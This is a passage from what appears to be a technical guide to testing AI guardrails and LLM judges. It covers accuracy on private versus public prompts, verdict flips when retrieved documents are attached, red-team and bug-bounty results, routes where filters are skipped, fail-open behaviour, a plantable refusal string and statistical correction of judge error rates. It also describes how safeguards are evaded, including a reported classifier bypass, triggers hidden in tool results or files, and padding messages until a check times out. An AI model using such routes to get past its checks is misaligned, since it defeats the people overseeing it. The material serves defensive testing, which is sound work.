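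Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, at 85.3%. It scored 91.0% on the public prompts and 33.8% on the new ones. The quotable figure of 57.2% is this one model's fall in percentage points. Across the nine models for which Young lists both scores, the average fall was about 32 points.

Even these falls are hard to interpret, because accuracy combines performance on harmful and harmless prompts, and the two sets contain very different shares of each. Young's totals imply that about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with 10 of the 145 new ones. A guardrail that let everything through would therefore be about 38% accurate on the public set and 7% accurate on the new one. Sensitivity can be calculated separately from Young's published rates, to within a few percentage points.

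| Guardrail | Reported fall in accuracy | Sensitivity on public prompts | Sensitivity on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 points | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 37.9 points | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 26.2 points | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 6.5 points | 49–51% | 46–53% |

The ranges allow for every possible result on the ten harmless new prompts. Qwen3Guard's fall is still very large after the correction. LlamaGuard-3-8B's fall mostly disappears, because the model missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets.

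The correction also weakens Young's main recommendation, which is to judge guardrails by how well they generalise to new prompts instead of by overall accuracy. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B does best on that measure, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in either set and wrongly flagged a third of the harmless ones. A guardrail that blocked nothing would have no gap in sensitivity between the two sets. Sensitivity on new prompts, together with the false-alarm rate, is a better basis for choosing a guardrail than the size of the gap.

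It is less clear why Qwen3Guard fell so far. It may have been trained on the public prompts, but Young acknowledges that the data cannot prove this. The new prompts may also be harder, since Young chose styles expected to succeed. Some labels are debatable. One published example asks how to get access to a company's vendor database, which an honest vendor might also want to know. Young reports high agreement between the people who labelled the new prompts (a kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect), but a guardrail's own policy may still not cover such requests. With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about eight points. Even so, a fall of more than 50 points is too large to dismiss on these grounds, and the advice to test on private prompts stands.

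### When the guardrail also reads documents

Many systems look up documents and add them to the user's request before the model answers, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). If the guardrail receives this longer text, its error rates may differ from those on the request alone. In October 2025, *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues) measured this effect on five guardrails: three versions of Meta's Llama Guard and two general OpenAI models instructed to act as guardrails.

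Researchers took 6,795 harmful requests from seven public collections and had each guardrail judge each one twice, first the request by itself and then the request with five related Wikipedia passages attached. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which it changed. The researchers also had each guardrail judge 54,179 replies from eight language models, both with and without the passages in view.

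| | Checking requests | Checking replies |
|---|---|---|
| Average flip rate | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guardrails | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Flips from a right verdict to a wrong one | 72% | 64% of 150 flips checked by hand |

Adding one passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more had little further effect. Random passages also changed verdicts, though often somewhat fewer than relevant ones did. A guardrail's stability ranking also depended on whether it was checking requests or replies. OpenAI's smaller model was the second most stable on requests and the least stable on replies, so results from one task are a poor guide to the other.

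When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 safe requests that resemble harmful ones, about 14% of verdicts flipped, but only a third of those flips were new false alarms. The guardrails were therefore more likely to answer "safe" when harmless text surrounded a request, which reduced their false alarms and increased their misses. This is much like raising the threshold, so a team could partly correct for it by choosing the threshold on inputs that include documents. But 28% of the flips on harmful requests went from "safe" to "unsafe", correcting an earlier miss, which a pure shift towards "safe" can't explain. Some of the instability is closer to noise, which no threshold can remove.

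Two simple remedies had little effect. Having OpenAI's larger model reason more before its verdict cut its flip rate by only about 0.5 points on requests and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guardrails to ignore the documents reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five guardrails, a larger share of the flips on requests went from right to wrong.

The flip rate needs no labels, so a team can easily measure it on its own traffic. It doesn't replace error rates, because a guardrail that passes everything never flips. The retailer can avoid the problem in its input guardrail by sending it only the customer's message. Its output guardrail needs the refund policy to recognise a false promise, so every test of that guardrail should include the policy text.

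### Testing against determined attackers

Unlike a fixed list of prompts, a hired attacker learns from each block and tries again. Testing with hired attackers is meant to measure how much effort a bypass takes and how much harm it allows. A useful report includes who attacked, how long they tried, what access they had and what they achieved. A success rate alone is hard to interpret because it depends on how long the attackers kept trying.

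Before it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, in which outsiders earn rewards for finding flaws. More than 1,000 hours of testing produced no universal jailbreak, meaning a bypass that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. An external partner found that the model complied with none of its harmful single-message cybersecurity requests, with or without 30 publicly known bypass techniques. This last result is the least informative, because a developer can prepare for public techniques, as it can for public test prompts. The Institute's progress is more informative than the bounty result, because it suggests that a skilled team with more time might succeed.

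Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) proposes scoring bypasses on how far they take a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of harmful task they unlock, how little effort an attack then requires, and how easy the technique is to find. These scores usefully supplement a miss rate, which counts trivial and disastrous misses equally.

### Fable 5's classifiers after launch

Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block too much, and said that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure counts correct and incorrect blocks together, across all subjects, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also measured per session, and a session can contain many requests. If blocks were independent, a block rate of 0.26% per request would affect about 5% of 20-request sessions. The average also hides differences between users, since a biologist could be blocked in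 almost every session while most programmers rarely were.

Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers reported a bypass that led Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic retrained a classifier before restoring the withdrawn model on July 1. It reports that the new classifier blocks the specific technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The 99% figure shows that the repair worked against a known attack the classifier was trained to stop, but it doesn't estimate how well the classifier would block a new technique. Anthropic also says that US government testers examined the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, but it gives no error rates from those tests.

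Anthropic regards the bypass as minor because much weaker models could produce the same results. It says its classifiers deliberately block a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. By this account, the bypass reached the margin but not the harmful core. That is a reasonable view of the severity, but the margin complicates the error rates. A margin request that gets through counts as a miss if requests are labeled by the blocking rule, but as a correct pass if they are labeled by actual harm. Likewise, a blocked exam question about giraffes counts as either a correct block or a false alarm. Developers who use a margin should label margin cases separately and report results for violations, margin cases and clearly acceptable requests as three categories.

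In August, Anthropic changed its biology classifier to block fewer harmless requests. According to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology requests went to a weaker model about 85% less often than before. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly get through, while requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design remain blocked.

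This is good evidence of fewer false alarms, because a classifier that blocked almost all biology must have blocked mostly harmless requests, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new version misses. In the example of a million requests, cutting the 10,940 blocks by 85% would leave 1,641. Those could be all 950 of the correct blocks and 691 false alarms, or just 100 correct blocks and 1,541 false alarms. In the second case, the guardrail would miss 850 harmful requests that it used to block. Anthropic says only that it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research requests. It does not say what share of such requests the old and new versions caught, or whether attackers tested the new version before its release.

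Anthropic gave fuller figures for cybersecurity when it released Fable 5.1 in September. It reported 60% fewer false positives, partly because its policy now lets users look for software vulnerabilities. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* described the change as roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users, which is a different measure. A rule change can reduce blocks without making the classifier better at telling good requests from bad ones. To separate the effect of the new rules from any improvement in the classifier, Anthropic would have to score the old and new classifiers on the same cases under the new rules.

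Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports tests of its cybersecurity classifiers for both kinds of error. The classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning they flag all or nearly all of them, and they block far less defensive coding than Fable 5's did. But Anthropic drew the vulnerability-finding test cases from traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, so those cases could not include harmful requests that the probes missed. In the deployed guardrail, a fast probe also screens all traffic and passes only what it flags to a more careful classifier, so the classifier cannot catch what the probe misses. If the probe flags 96% of violations and the classifier catches 97% of those, the guardrail catches about 93% overall, and improving the classifier alone can never raise that above 96%.

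The card says that Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5, and its contents list no comparable test of what the biology classifiers catch. Anthropic may have good reason to withhold details that would help someone build a weapon, but an overall catch rate reveals little, and Anthropic already publishes one for cybersecurity. The most useful addition would be the share of harmful biology requests, from a fixed, private set, that the classifiers blocked before the August update and the share they block now.

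## How do you check that a guardrail is running and that its block takes effect?

A guardrail protects the system only if the system calls it, waits for its verdict and acts on that verdict. Accuracy tests don't check this, because they send cases straight to the guardrail. Testers therefore send the full system a request that the guardrail is certain to block, then confirm that the action it should have prevented did not happen. They have to repeat this on every route a request can take to the model or a tool, since a guardrail that works on one route may be missing from another.

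Klymok (2025), in *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working*, reports attaching a content filter to a GPT-4.1 deployment on Microsoft's platform and setting it to block at medium severity. An agent built on that deployment answered every test prompt as if there were no filter. A Microsoft moderator replied that the filter triggered when someone tested the model directly but not when an agent called it. A test of the model alone would therefore have missed the problem. The moderator suggested using a separate content check until the product team fixed it.

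### A pair of requests for each route

The retailer can test each route by sending two messages in a copy of the system that uses a test payment account. In the first, a simulated customer asks for a refund on a broken $38 kettle. The second is the same message plus a trigger, which is text that the guardrail must always block. For the second message, the tester checks the records for a call to the guardrail and a verdict of "block". The test passes only if no refund appears in the order record or the payment account.

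A "block" in the log doesn't prove that the guardrail stopped the action, because the block may have come too late. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the documentation for its agent toolkit, says that an input guardrail runs alongside the main model by default, so the model may already have used its tools when the guardrail triggers. The retailer's log could show a correct block half a second after the refund went out. Developers can change a setting to make the guardrail finish before the model starts, but this slows replies.

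The test needs the message without the trigger because a missing refund can have other causes, such as a broken payment account. Comparing the two results narrows down the fault.

| Message with trigger | Same message without it | Likely state of the guardrail |
|---|---|---|
| No refund | Refund | Working |
| Refund | Refund | Absent, ignored or failing open |
| No refund | No refund | Failing closed, or something else is broken |
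| Refund | No refund | Verdict reversed |

The first code sample in OpenAI's *Guardrails* contains a reversed verdict. The sample is meant to stop a customer-service agent from doing maths homework, but its condition triggers when the message is *not* homework. A developer who copied it would block ordinary customers and let the homework through. The same sample in OpenAI's guide to guardrails and human review has the correct condition.

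### Routes on which the check can be missing

| Route | Why the check may be missing | How the retailer can send the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Streamed reply | The customer sees text before the check finishes | Have the model repeat the trigger early in a long reply, and record the customer's screen |
| Tool result | The guardrail reads only the customer's message | Put the trigger in an order's delivery note |
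| Uploaded file | The guardrail does not read files | Put the trigger in a PDF receipt |
| Second agent | The guardrail covers only the first agent | Have the first agent hand over a case that contains the trigger |
| Retry | The retry code calls the model directly | Make the first attempt fail so that the software sends the message again |
| Fallback model | The second model has its own settings | Disconnect the main model, then send the trigger |
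| New API version | A method or field has changed | Repeat all the tests before switching versions |

**Streamed replies.** Many services display a reply while the model is still writing it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a synchronous mode, which holds back each chunk of text until the guardrail has scanned it, and an asynchronous mode, which sends text immediately and blocks later chunks once it finds a violation. In the asynchronous mode that Microsoft documented in October 2024, the warning could come about 1,000 characters after the violation, which is enough text to reveal another customer's name, address and order history. After a block, the retailer's software still has to handle the text already on the screen, and Anthropic tells developers to discard any partial output. Testers should therefore record everything the customer saw, including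 text that later disappeared.

**Tools and other agents.** Microsoft's Foundry platform can check an agent's user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output. But a guardrail assigned to an agent completely replaces the one on its model. In an example from Microsoft, the agent's guardrail checks for violence only in the user's input and the final output, so tool calls and responses aren't scanned for it. OpenAI's tool guardrails cover function tools that the developer defines, but not OpenAI's hosted tools or the built-in tools for operating a computer. The Japanese edition of OpenAI's guide adds that handovers between agents also bypass these guardrails.

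Default settings also differ. Kong's *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*, for a gateway that sits between applications and models, checks only inputs unless the developer changes a setting. A similar product, agentgateway, includes tool results by default but lets developers exclude them. If excluding them leaves no text to send, it skips the check.

**Fallback models and API changes.** A test of the fallback route is valid only if the fallback model handled the message. UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for its Inspect testing tool, says that Inspect records which model produced each answer. It also warns that Anthropic's automatic fallback works only on Anthropic's own API, and that Inspect ignores the option on three other cloud platforms. Moving to another platform can therefore remove a route that the team has tested. Field names can also differ, even within Microsoft's documentation.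 One page reports a failed filter check in a field called "content_filter_results", while another uses "content_filter_result". A monitoring program that looks for only one name could miss every failure reported under the other.

Some guardrails run on every route but block nothing. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that when a team turns on Model Armor, Google's screening service, for a whole project, it inspects traffic but doesn't block it by default. Mend's *Enforcement* describes a guardrail library that returns verdicts but doesn't act on them unless the developer asks it to, and Databricks offers a dry-run mode. These modes let teams try a new guardrail on live traffic, but it is easy to forget to turn blocking on.

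Any list of routes may be incomplete. To find missing routes, the retailer can check whether every refund in its order records has a guardrail verdict. If it paid 5,000 refunds last month and only 4,930 have a verdict, 70 went out without a recorded check. The records of those 70 should show which route each one took. This comparison also works on live traffic.

### Harmless triggers

Antivirus software has had a standard test file for decades. EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* describes a harmless file, developed by two antivirus research organisations, that lets people test how a scanner responds without using a real virus. *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2018), guidance from the industry testing-standards body AMTSO, states that the file is for checking that security software is installed and active.

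Detecting the file doesn't show that a scanner can recognise real viruses. Webroot compares the file to the test button on a smoke detector, which doesn't measure how good the detector is. Similarly, a guardrail could block its test trigger every time and still miss every real fraud.

Antivirus testers also use the file to check individual routes. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* is a web page that starts downloading the file when opened. If the download succeeds, the security software either is badly configured or falls short of industry practice. Abrams (1999) found that most scanners did not detect the test string if any other characters came before it. An AI guardrail's detection may also depend on the trigger's position, so the retailer should put its trigger where real violations would appear, in the middle of an ordinary message.

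In September 2025, Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* page offered something similar for AI systems, a special string that developers could send to test how their application handled a refusal. The current page no longer lists it. A public trigger can be misused. zabuqasem's *[Deprecated] Break LLM Workflows with Claude's Refusal Magic String*, which summarizes work by Nick Frichette, explains that someone could plant the string in a document or shared chat, and the application would keep refusing for as long as the string stayed in the conversation history.

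That persistence can also spoil a test. Anthropic warns that a conversation will keep producing refusals unless the developer removes the message that caused the first one. If testers send ten attacks in one conversation and the first is refused, the guardrail may appear to pass the other nine tests only because the first attack is still in the conversation, so each attack needs its own.

If the provider doesn't supply a test string, a team can make its own and keep it private. If a simple text match recognises the string before the classifier runs, the test will pass even when the classifier has crashed. The retailer should therefore also send an obvious violation that the classifier scores far above its threshold. Google recommends testing Model Armor this way, with a prompt that breaks the configured rules, and checking that the reply names Model Armor as the reason for the block.

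### What providers' filters do when they are unavailable

According to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*, Azure's filter still failed open in April 2026, as it had in October 2024. Google's integration also fails open and, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*, an OpenAI guardrail library does so by default.

| Service | When the check cannot run | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Azure OpenAI | The request completes unfiltered | A normal success code, with an error message inside the reply |
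| Google's Model Armor integration | The platform skips the check and continues | A reply with no block signal, just as for a clean message |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library, by default | The request continues | A verdict of "not triggered", just as for a clean message |
| OpenAI's Guardrails library, strict mode | The library raises an error | An error that the application must handle |

OpenAI calls its default mode "Fail-Safe" and its strict mode "Fail-Secure". The name "Fail-Safe" could mislead readers into thinking that unchecked messages are stopped, when the default lets them continue. Mend's library also continues by default when a check fails to run, but it records the failure in a separate field so developers can tell it from a clean result.

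Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor*, the documentation for a test tool, concludes that a reply without a block signal does not prove that screening took place. It advises developers to turn on logging and count skipped checks separately from checks that found nothing. Developers cannot rely on error rates instead, because Azure returns a success code when its filter did not run, and Anthropic returns one when its classifier has blocked a reply.

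The outcome of the same fault can also depend on the route a request takes. LiteLLM, another gateway, can send attachments to Model Armor, and by default it blocks an attachment if Model Armor returns an error. Google's own integration would let the request continue after the same error.

Configuration faults often behave differently from outages. Google still reports permission and quota problems when blocking is on, and a request fails if its screening template does not exist in the region. A user reported in Microsoft Q&A (2026) that Azure had begun rejecting requests because of an invalid filter policy, and replacing the filter fixed it. A tester who simulates an outage by deleting the filter's settings may therefore see requests fail and wrongly conclude that the service fails closed during an outage.

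### Working through an outage

Suppose the retailer's input guardrail has a 500-millisecond time limit and exceeds it for two hours one busy afternoon. In that time 400 messages arrive, 4 of which are violations. At its usual sensitivity of 85%, the guardrail would have caught 3.4 of those violations on average.

If the guardrail fails closed, about 396 honest customers have to wait for staff, which costs roughly $790 at $2 each, assuming there are enough staff to handle them. If it fails open, 3.4 extra violations reach the model. Failing open is therefore cheaper unless those violations cost more than about $230 each on average, which is unlikely with the $200 hold in place.

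The result depends on violations staying rare. If fraudsters discover the outage and 20 of the 400 messages are violations, failing open lets through 17 more than usual, and the break-even cost falls to about $45 per miss. Akka's *Streaming and flow control*, a software vendor's guide, argues that a check that fails open stops enforcing under the load that makes enforcement matter. This argument is strongest when attackers can cause the overload themselves. They may not need a full outage. If long messages take longer to check, an attacker could add filler until the check times out.

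To find out what the system does when the guardrail fails, the tester places a small program between the two that can delay or change the guardrail's answers. This is a form of fault injection, which means causing a failure on purpose.

1. With no delay, send the pair of refund messages and confirm that only the one without the trigger leads to a refund.
2. Delay each answer by an amount that keeps the total just under 500 milliseconds. The results should not change. If they do, the real time limit is shorter than the team thinks.
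3. Increase the delay to two seconds. Two refunds mean that the guardrail failed open. If there are none and both conversations are in the staff queue, it failed closed.
4. Replace the delay with a refused connection, then an error message, then an unreadable answer. Different code may handle each of these, so one can fail open while another fails closed.
5. Remove the fault and send the pair again, in case the system has stopped calling the guardrail.

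At each step with a fault, the tester should also confirm that the log records a failed check and that an alert reaches someone who can respond.

A retailer that uses Azure's built-in filter cannot do all of this, because the filter runs inside Microsoft's service. The retailer can still feed its own software a made-up reply containing Microsoft's error message, and confirm that the software withholds the reply or sends it through a second check.

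### When the test program is broken

*Our AI Passed Every Safety Test. We Still Had a Massive Problem* (2026) describes how the software company Tkxel tested its assistant for ordering catering. The assistant passed all eight attack tests, but engineers later found that seven of the attacks had never reached the model. The software had answered them with the fixed greeting that opened every conversation, which it produced without calling the model, so those seven tests confirmed only that the greeting did not reveal secrets or accept a credit card.

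The program that compared each new version with earlier ones was also faulty. It saved the safety results but never read them. When the engineers gave it a version that resisted an attack and then one that didn't, it reported no change. Its formula for quality scores treated higher numbers as better, so applying it to safety results would have counted more breaches as an improvement. The company sells AI engineering services and has a commercial interest in publishing such accounts, but the faults are specific and easy to reproduce.

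Test programs can also miss blocks that work, which could lead a team to spend days repairing a working guardrail. Promptfoo explains that when Model Armor blocks a model's reply, Promptfoo's tool treats the block as a general provider error, so it does not reach the usual guardrail check.

Switching the guardrail off on purpose exposes many of these faults. Suppose the retailer's system passes all 40 of its attack tests with the guardrail on. The retailer then replaces the guardrail in its test copy of the system with a dummy that approves everything, and 31 tests still pass. In those 31, either the attack never reached the model or another control stopped it, so they don't show that the guardrail works. The retailer has to rewrite some of them so that they fail when the guardrail is off.

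The two sets of results also test the comparison program, which should report that the second set is clearly worse than the first. A dummy that blocks everything is also a useful check, because every ordinary refund test should then fail. If the suite contains only attacks, this dummy will get a perfect score.

The test should end by restoring the real guardrail and sending the pair of refund messages again. The release process should reject any version that still contains a dummy.

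## How is an automated judge tested before its verdicts are trusted?

Teams test a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of careful human graders on the same cases, and by planting known violations to see whether it finds them. The comparison gives the judge's sensitivity and specificity, which a team can use to correct the scores it reports. Without them, a score is hard to interpret because it mixes the agent's mistakes with the judge's.

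A judge's errors affect every score it produces. If the retailer's nightly judge wrongly fails one acceptable conversation in twenty, an agent that never makes a mistake will score 95%. Grading more conversations makes the score more precise but doesn't correct this error. The judge's errors can also change when the agent changes. If a new version writes shorter replies and the judge tends to fail short replies, the score drops even though customers get the same refunds.

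### Human labels

The retailer could begin with 300 finished conversations. As with the guardrail's test cases, two members of staff label each one independently. They use the judge's rubric and don't see its verdicts. With only one labeller, nobody could tell whether a disagreement came from a mistake by the judge, a mistake by the labeller or an unclear rubric.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users contradict them, shows why a judge's agreement with a human labeller should be compared with the agreement between two humans. One expert labelled 320 responses, and another independently labelled 100 of them. On the question of how each dispute ended, the two experts' agreement was only 0.54 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the judge's agreement of 0.52 with the first expert was nearly as good as the second expert's. In *When Consistency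 Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), by contrast, nine people rated 300 responses almost identically, so where a judge's ratings differed from theirs, the judge was very probably at fault.

Most cases in a random sample are easy to judge, so labelling one by hand reveals little about the difficult cases. *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a paper on compressing financial language models, focused its labelling on cases where two judges disagreed. A second judge graded 3,000 responses that the main judge had already graded, and the two disagreed on 252. One of the researchers then labelled all 252, plus 252 of the cases where the judges agreed, without seeing either verdict. With the two groups weighted by how common they were, the main judge matched the researcher on 91.4% of verdicts and the second judge on 90.0%. Switching to the second judge raised the scores by 4 to 15 points but did not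 reverse any significant difference between methods. Because scores can shift this much between judges, they mean little unless the report names the judge.

### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is misleading when most cases are acceptable. *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two safety judges on 400 replies to harmful requests.

| | Second judge: unsafe | Second judge: safe |
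|---|---|---|
| First judge: unsafe | 36 | 26 |
| First judge: safe | 13 | 325 |

The two judges agreed on 361 of 400 replies, or about 90%. But a program that always answered "safe" would have agreed with the first judge on 338, or 84.5%. The second judge passed 26 of the 62 replies that the first one flagged.

Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance. If *a* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected from two judges who flag cases at random, each at its own usual rate, then κ = (*a* − *e*)/(1 − *e*). Here *a* is 0.90 and *e* is 0.76, so κ is about 0.59. A kappa of 0 means the agreement is no better than chance.

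A judge can score worse than always giving the same answer. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a pilot with 54 cases, a small judge agreed with the human labels on safety risk 72.2% of the time but found none of the 11 risky cases. Always answering "no risk" would have scored 79.6%. A team that looked only at the 72.2% could easily have accepted this judge. The pilot is tiny, however, and one person wrote and labelled all the items.

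Kappa still doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, so it can't replace the two error rates. *Can Large Language Models Resolve Real Java Merge Conflicts?* (2026) tested a judge of software repairs on 292 cases with human labels. The judge accepted none of the bad repairs and only 64.6% of the good ones. If a bad repair counts as a violation, its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity was 64.6%. A score from such a judge will understate how good a system is, so it is useful as a lower bound.

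Testers also need to break the rates down by kind of violation, as they do for a guardrail, because a judge that catches nearly every rude reply may still miss most false promises about refunds.

### Planted violations

Serious violations are often too rare for a labelled sample to contain enough of them. Testers can create more by adding one known error to a copy of a correct record. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) did this with AI agents that look up patient records and place medical orders. Ghafouri started with 193 runs that had passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker, and made 416 faulty copies, each with one error, such as the wrong patient, a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory test. Six open-weight models judged the originals and the copies separately. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields,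 to check that the judges were not just reacting to change.

The main measure is the share of pairs in which a judge flags only the faulty copy, minus the share in which it flags only the original. A judge that flags everything scores 0, and a perfect judge scores 1. The table gives the results for judges instructed to check each step.

| What the judge sees | Score when the error leaves the final answer unchanged | Score when the final answer changes | False alarms on correct runs |
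|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The above and the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The above and the record system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The above and the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The first score had to be close to zero, since a judge that receives the same text twice has no basis for two different verdicts. Seeing the actual data mattered far more than seeing the agent's explanation, and the explanation made misreported values harder to catch. The retailer's judge should therefore receive the tool calls and order records as well as the chat. If the agent refunds the wrong item and then writes a polite confirmation that doesn't name it, the chat alone won't show the mistake.

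Although MedGemma was trained for medicine, it did worse than the general model of the same size and was the only one of the six judges to miss potentially dangerous overdoses.

Judges tend to do better on planted errors than on errors that occur naturally. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that withholds doubtful answers to database questions. For the kinds of error that an LLM judge was supposed to catch, the system withheld 70–90% of planted cases, but it withheld only 43.7% of the wrong answers that the model produced by itself. Even the planted figure overstates detection, because the system was already withholding over a third of the answers before anyone put an error in them. A test with planted errors can show that a judge misses a kind of error, but it is much weaker evidence that the judge will catch natural ones.

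Ordinary code did better than LLM judges wherever a rule could decide the verdict. In the database study, four rule-based checks withheld every planted error of the kind they were written to catch. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) planted faults in the evidence behind research claims. Two versions of an LLM judge found 307 and 318 of 484 faults, fewer than a rule-based checker given the same evidence, and their verdicts changed when the researchers ran the judges again. The retailer's refund tool already compares refunds with prices in code, leaving the judge to check what code can't, such as whether a reply promises something the policy doesn't offer.

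### Order, length and model family

Testers can vary features that should not affect the verdict, such as the order in which replies appear. A judge picking the better of two replies, for example from the old and new versions of the retailer's agent, may favour whichever comes first. To check for this, testers run every pair in both orders. Across all pairs, the reply in first position should then win half the time. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far judges departed from half. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 0.002 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B by 0.192, which means that one position won about 69% of the time. The cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash was off by 0.125, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about others in the same family.

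A judge's bias toward longer replies is harder to test because longer replies are sometimes better. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, measures how often human graders prefer the longer reply, subtracts that from the judge's rate, and counts only the excess as bias.

Favouritism towards a judge's own model family is similarly hard to measure, because a judge from a strong family may rank that family's replies highly simply because they are good. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) cancels out the quality of an answer by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used a regression that adjusts for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate, and found that judges were modestly less likely to fail replies from their own family.

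A judge can also be biased against its own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that 8 favoured their own output, 9 marked it down and 3 did neither. Choosing a judge from a different family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the judge accurate. In *EngTrace* (2025), which grades engineering solutions step by step, removing the judge from a model's own family changed the model's score by at most 0.006. Yet the same judges accepted at least 90% of the incorrect steps in nearly all the models' solutions.

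### Correcting the reported rate

Once the retailer knows its judge's error rates, it can work back from the share of conversations the judge flags to the share that are really violations. Let *t* be the true violation rate, *q*₁ the sensitivity and *q*₀ the specificity. The judge flags a share *q*₁ of the violations and a share 1 − *q*₀ of the acceptable conversations, so the rate it reports is

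*p* = *t*·*q*₁ + (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*₀).

Collecting the terms in *t* gives *p* = (1 − *q*₀) + *t*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1), and therefore

*t* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the judge reports the following.

| True violation rate | Rate the judge reports |
|---|---|
| 1% | 30.6% |
| 10% | 36% |
| 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 75% |
| 90% | 84% |

At a true rate of 1%, nearly all the flags are false alarms. The judge also understates changes in the violation rate. If the retailer cuts its true rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate only falls from 31.2% to 30.6%, and a manager would probably conclude that nothing had changed. The reported rate is correct only when the true rate is 75%, because misses and false alarms then cancel out.

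Rogan and Gladen published this correction for disease screening in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to LLM judges, but takes a correct answer as the positive case. If violations are the positive case instead, the paper's *q*₁ (the share of correct answers the judge accepts) is specificity, and its *q*₀ (the share of wrong answers the judge rejects) is sensitivity.

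Mixing up the two conventions can produce an impossible estimate. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of acceptable conversations and catches 70% of violations. If 1% of conversations are violations, the judge flags 10.6% of all conversations. From that figure, the formula correctly gives 1% when the judge's two rates are in the right places, but −32% when they are swapped.

### The uncertainty of the corrected rate

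The corrected rate inherits uncertainty from both the graded conversations and the labelled ones. If the judge grades *n* conversations, and staff have labelled *m*₁ violations and *m*₀ acceptable conversations to estimate its error rates, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)²·*q*₀(1 − *q*₀)/*m*₀ + *t*²·*q*₁(1 − *q*₁)/*m*₁] / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)².

A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 times the square root of this on either side. (Lee and colleagues add small adjustments that make the interval more reliable when there are few labels.)

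Suppose a judge flags 306 of 1,000 conversations. In testing, it correctly classified 90 of 100 labelled violations and 70 of 100 labelled acceptable conversations. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated violation rate of 1%, with an interval from 0 to about 17%. About 90% of the variance comes from having only 100 labelled acceptable conversations, so grading more conversations with the judge or labelling more violations would hardly narrow the interval. Labelling 1,000 acceptable conversations instead of 100 would lower the upper limit to about 8%.

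Staff could estimate the violation rate better without the judge. If they read 200 random conversations and found 2 violations, they would also estimate 1%, with an interval from about 0.1% to 3.6%. A judge with many false alarms is a poor tool for measuring a rare problem, even after the correction. It may still help staff find conversations they should read.

The formula's denominator, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is the share of violations that the judge flags minus the share of acceptable conversations that it flags. When *q*₀ + *q*₁ equals 1, the two shares are equal, so the reported rate doesn't depend on the true one and the formula divides by zero. When the sum is close to 1, the correction magnifies chance errors in *p*. For example, a sensitivity of 0.55 and a specificity of 0.50 give a J of 0.05, so the correction multiplies those errors by 20.

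Too few labels can also make the corrected rates badly wrong. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a film catalogue with only three labels of one class, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Negative rates are obviously wrong, but the same error in the other direction would have looked like an ordinary result.

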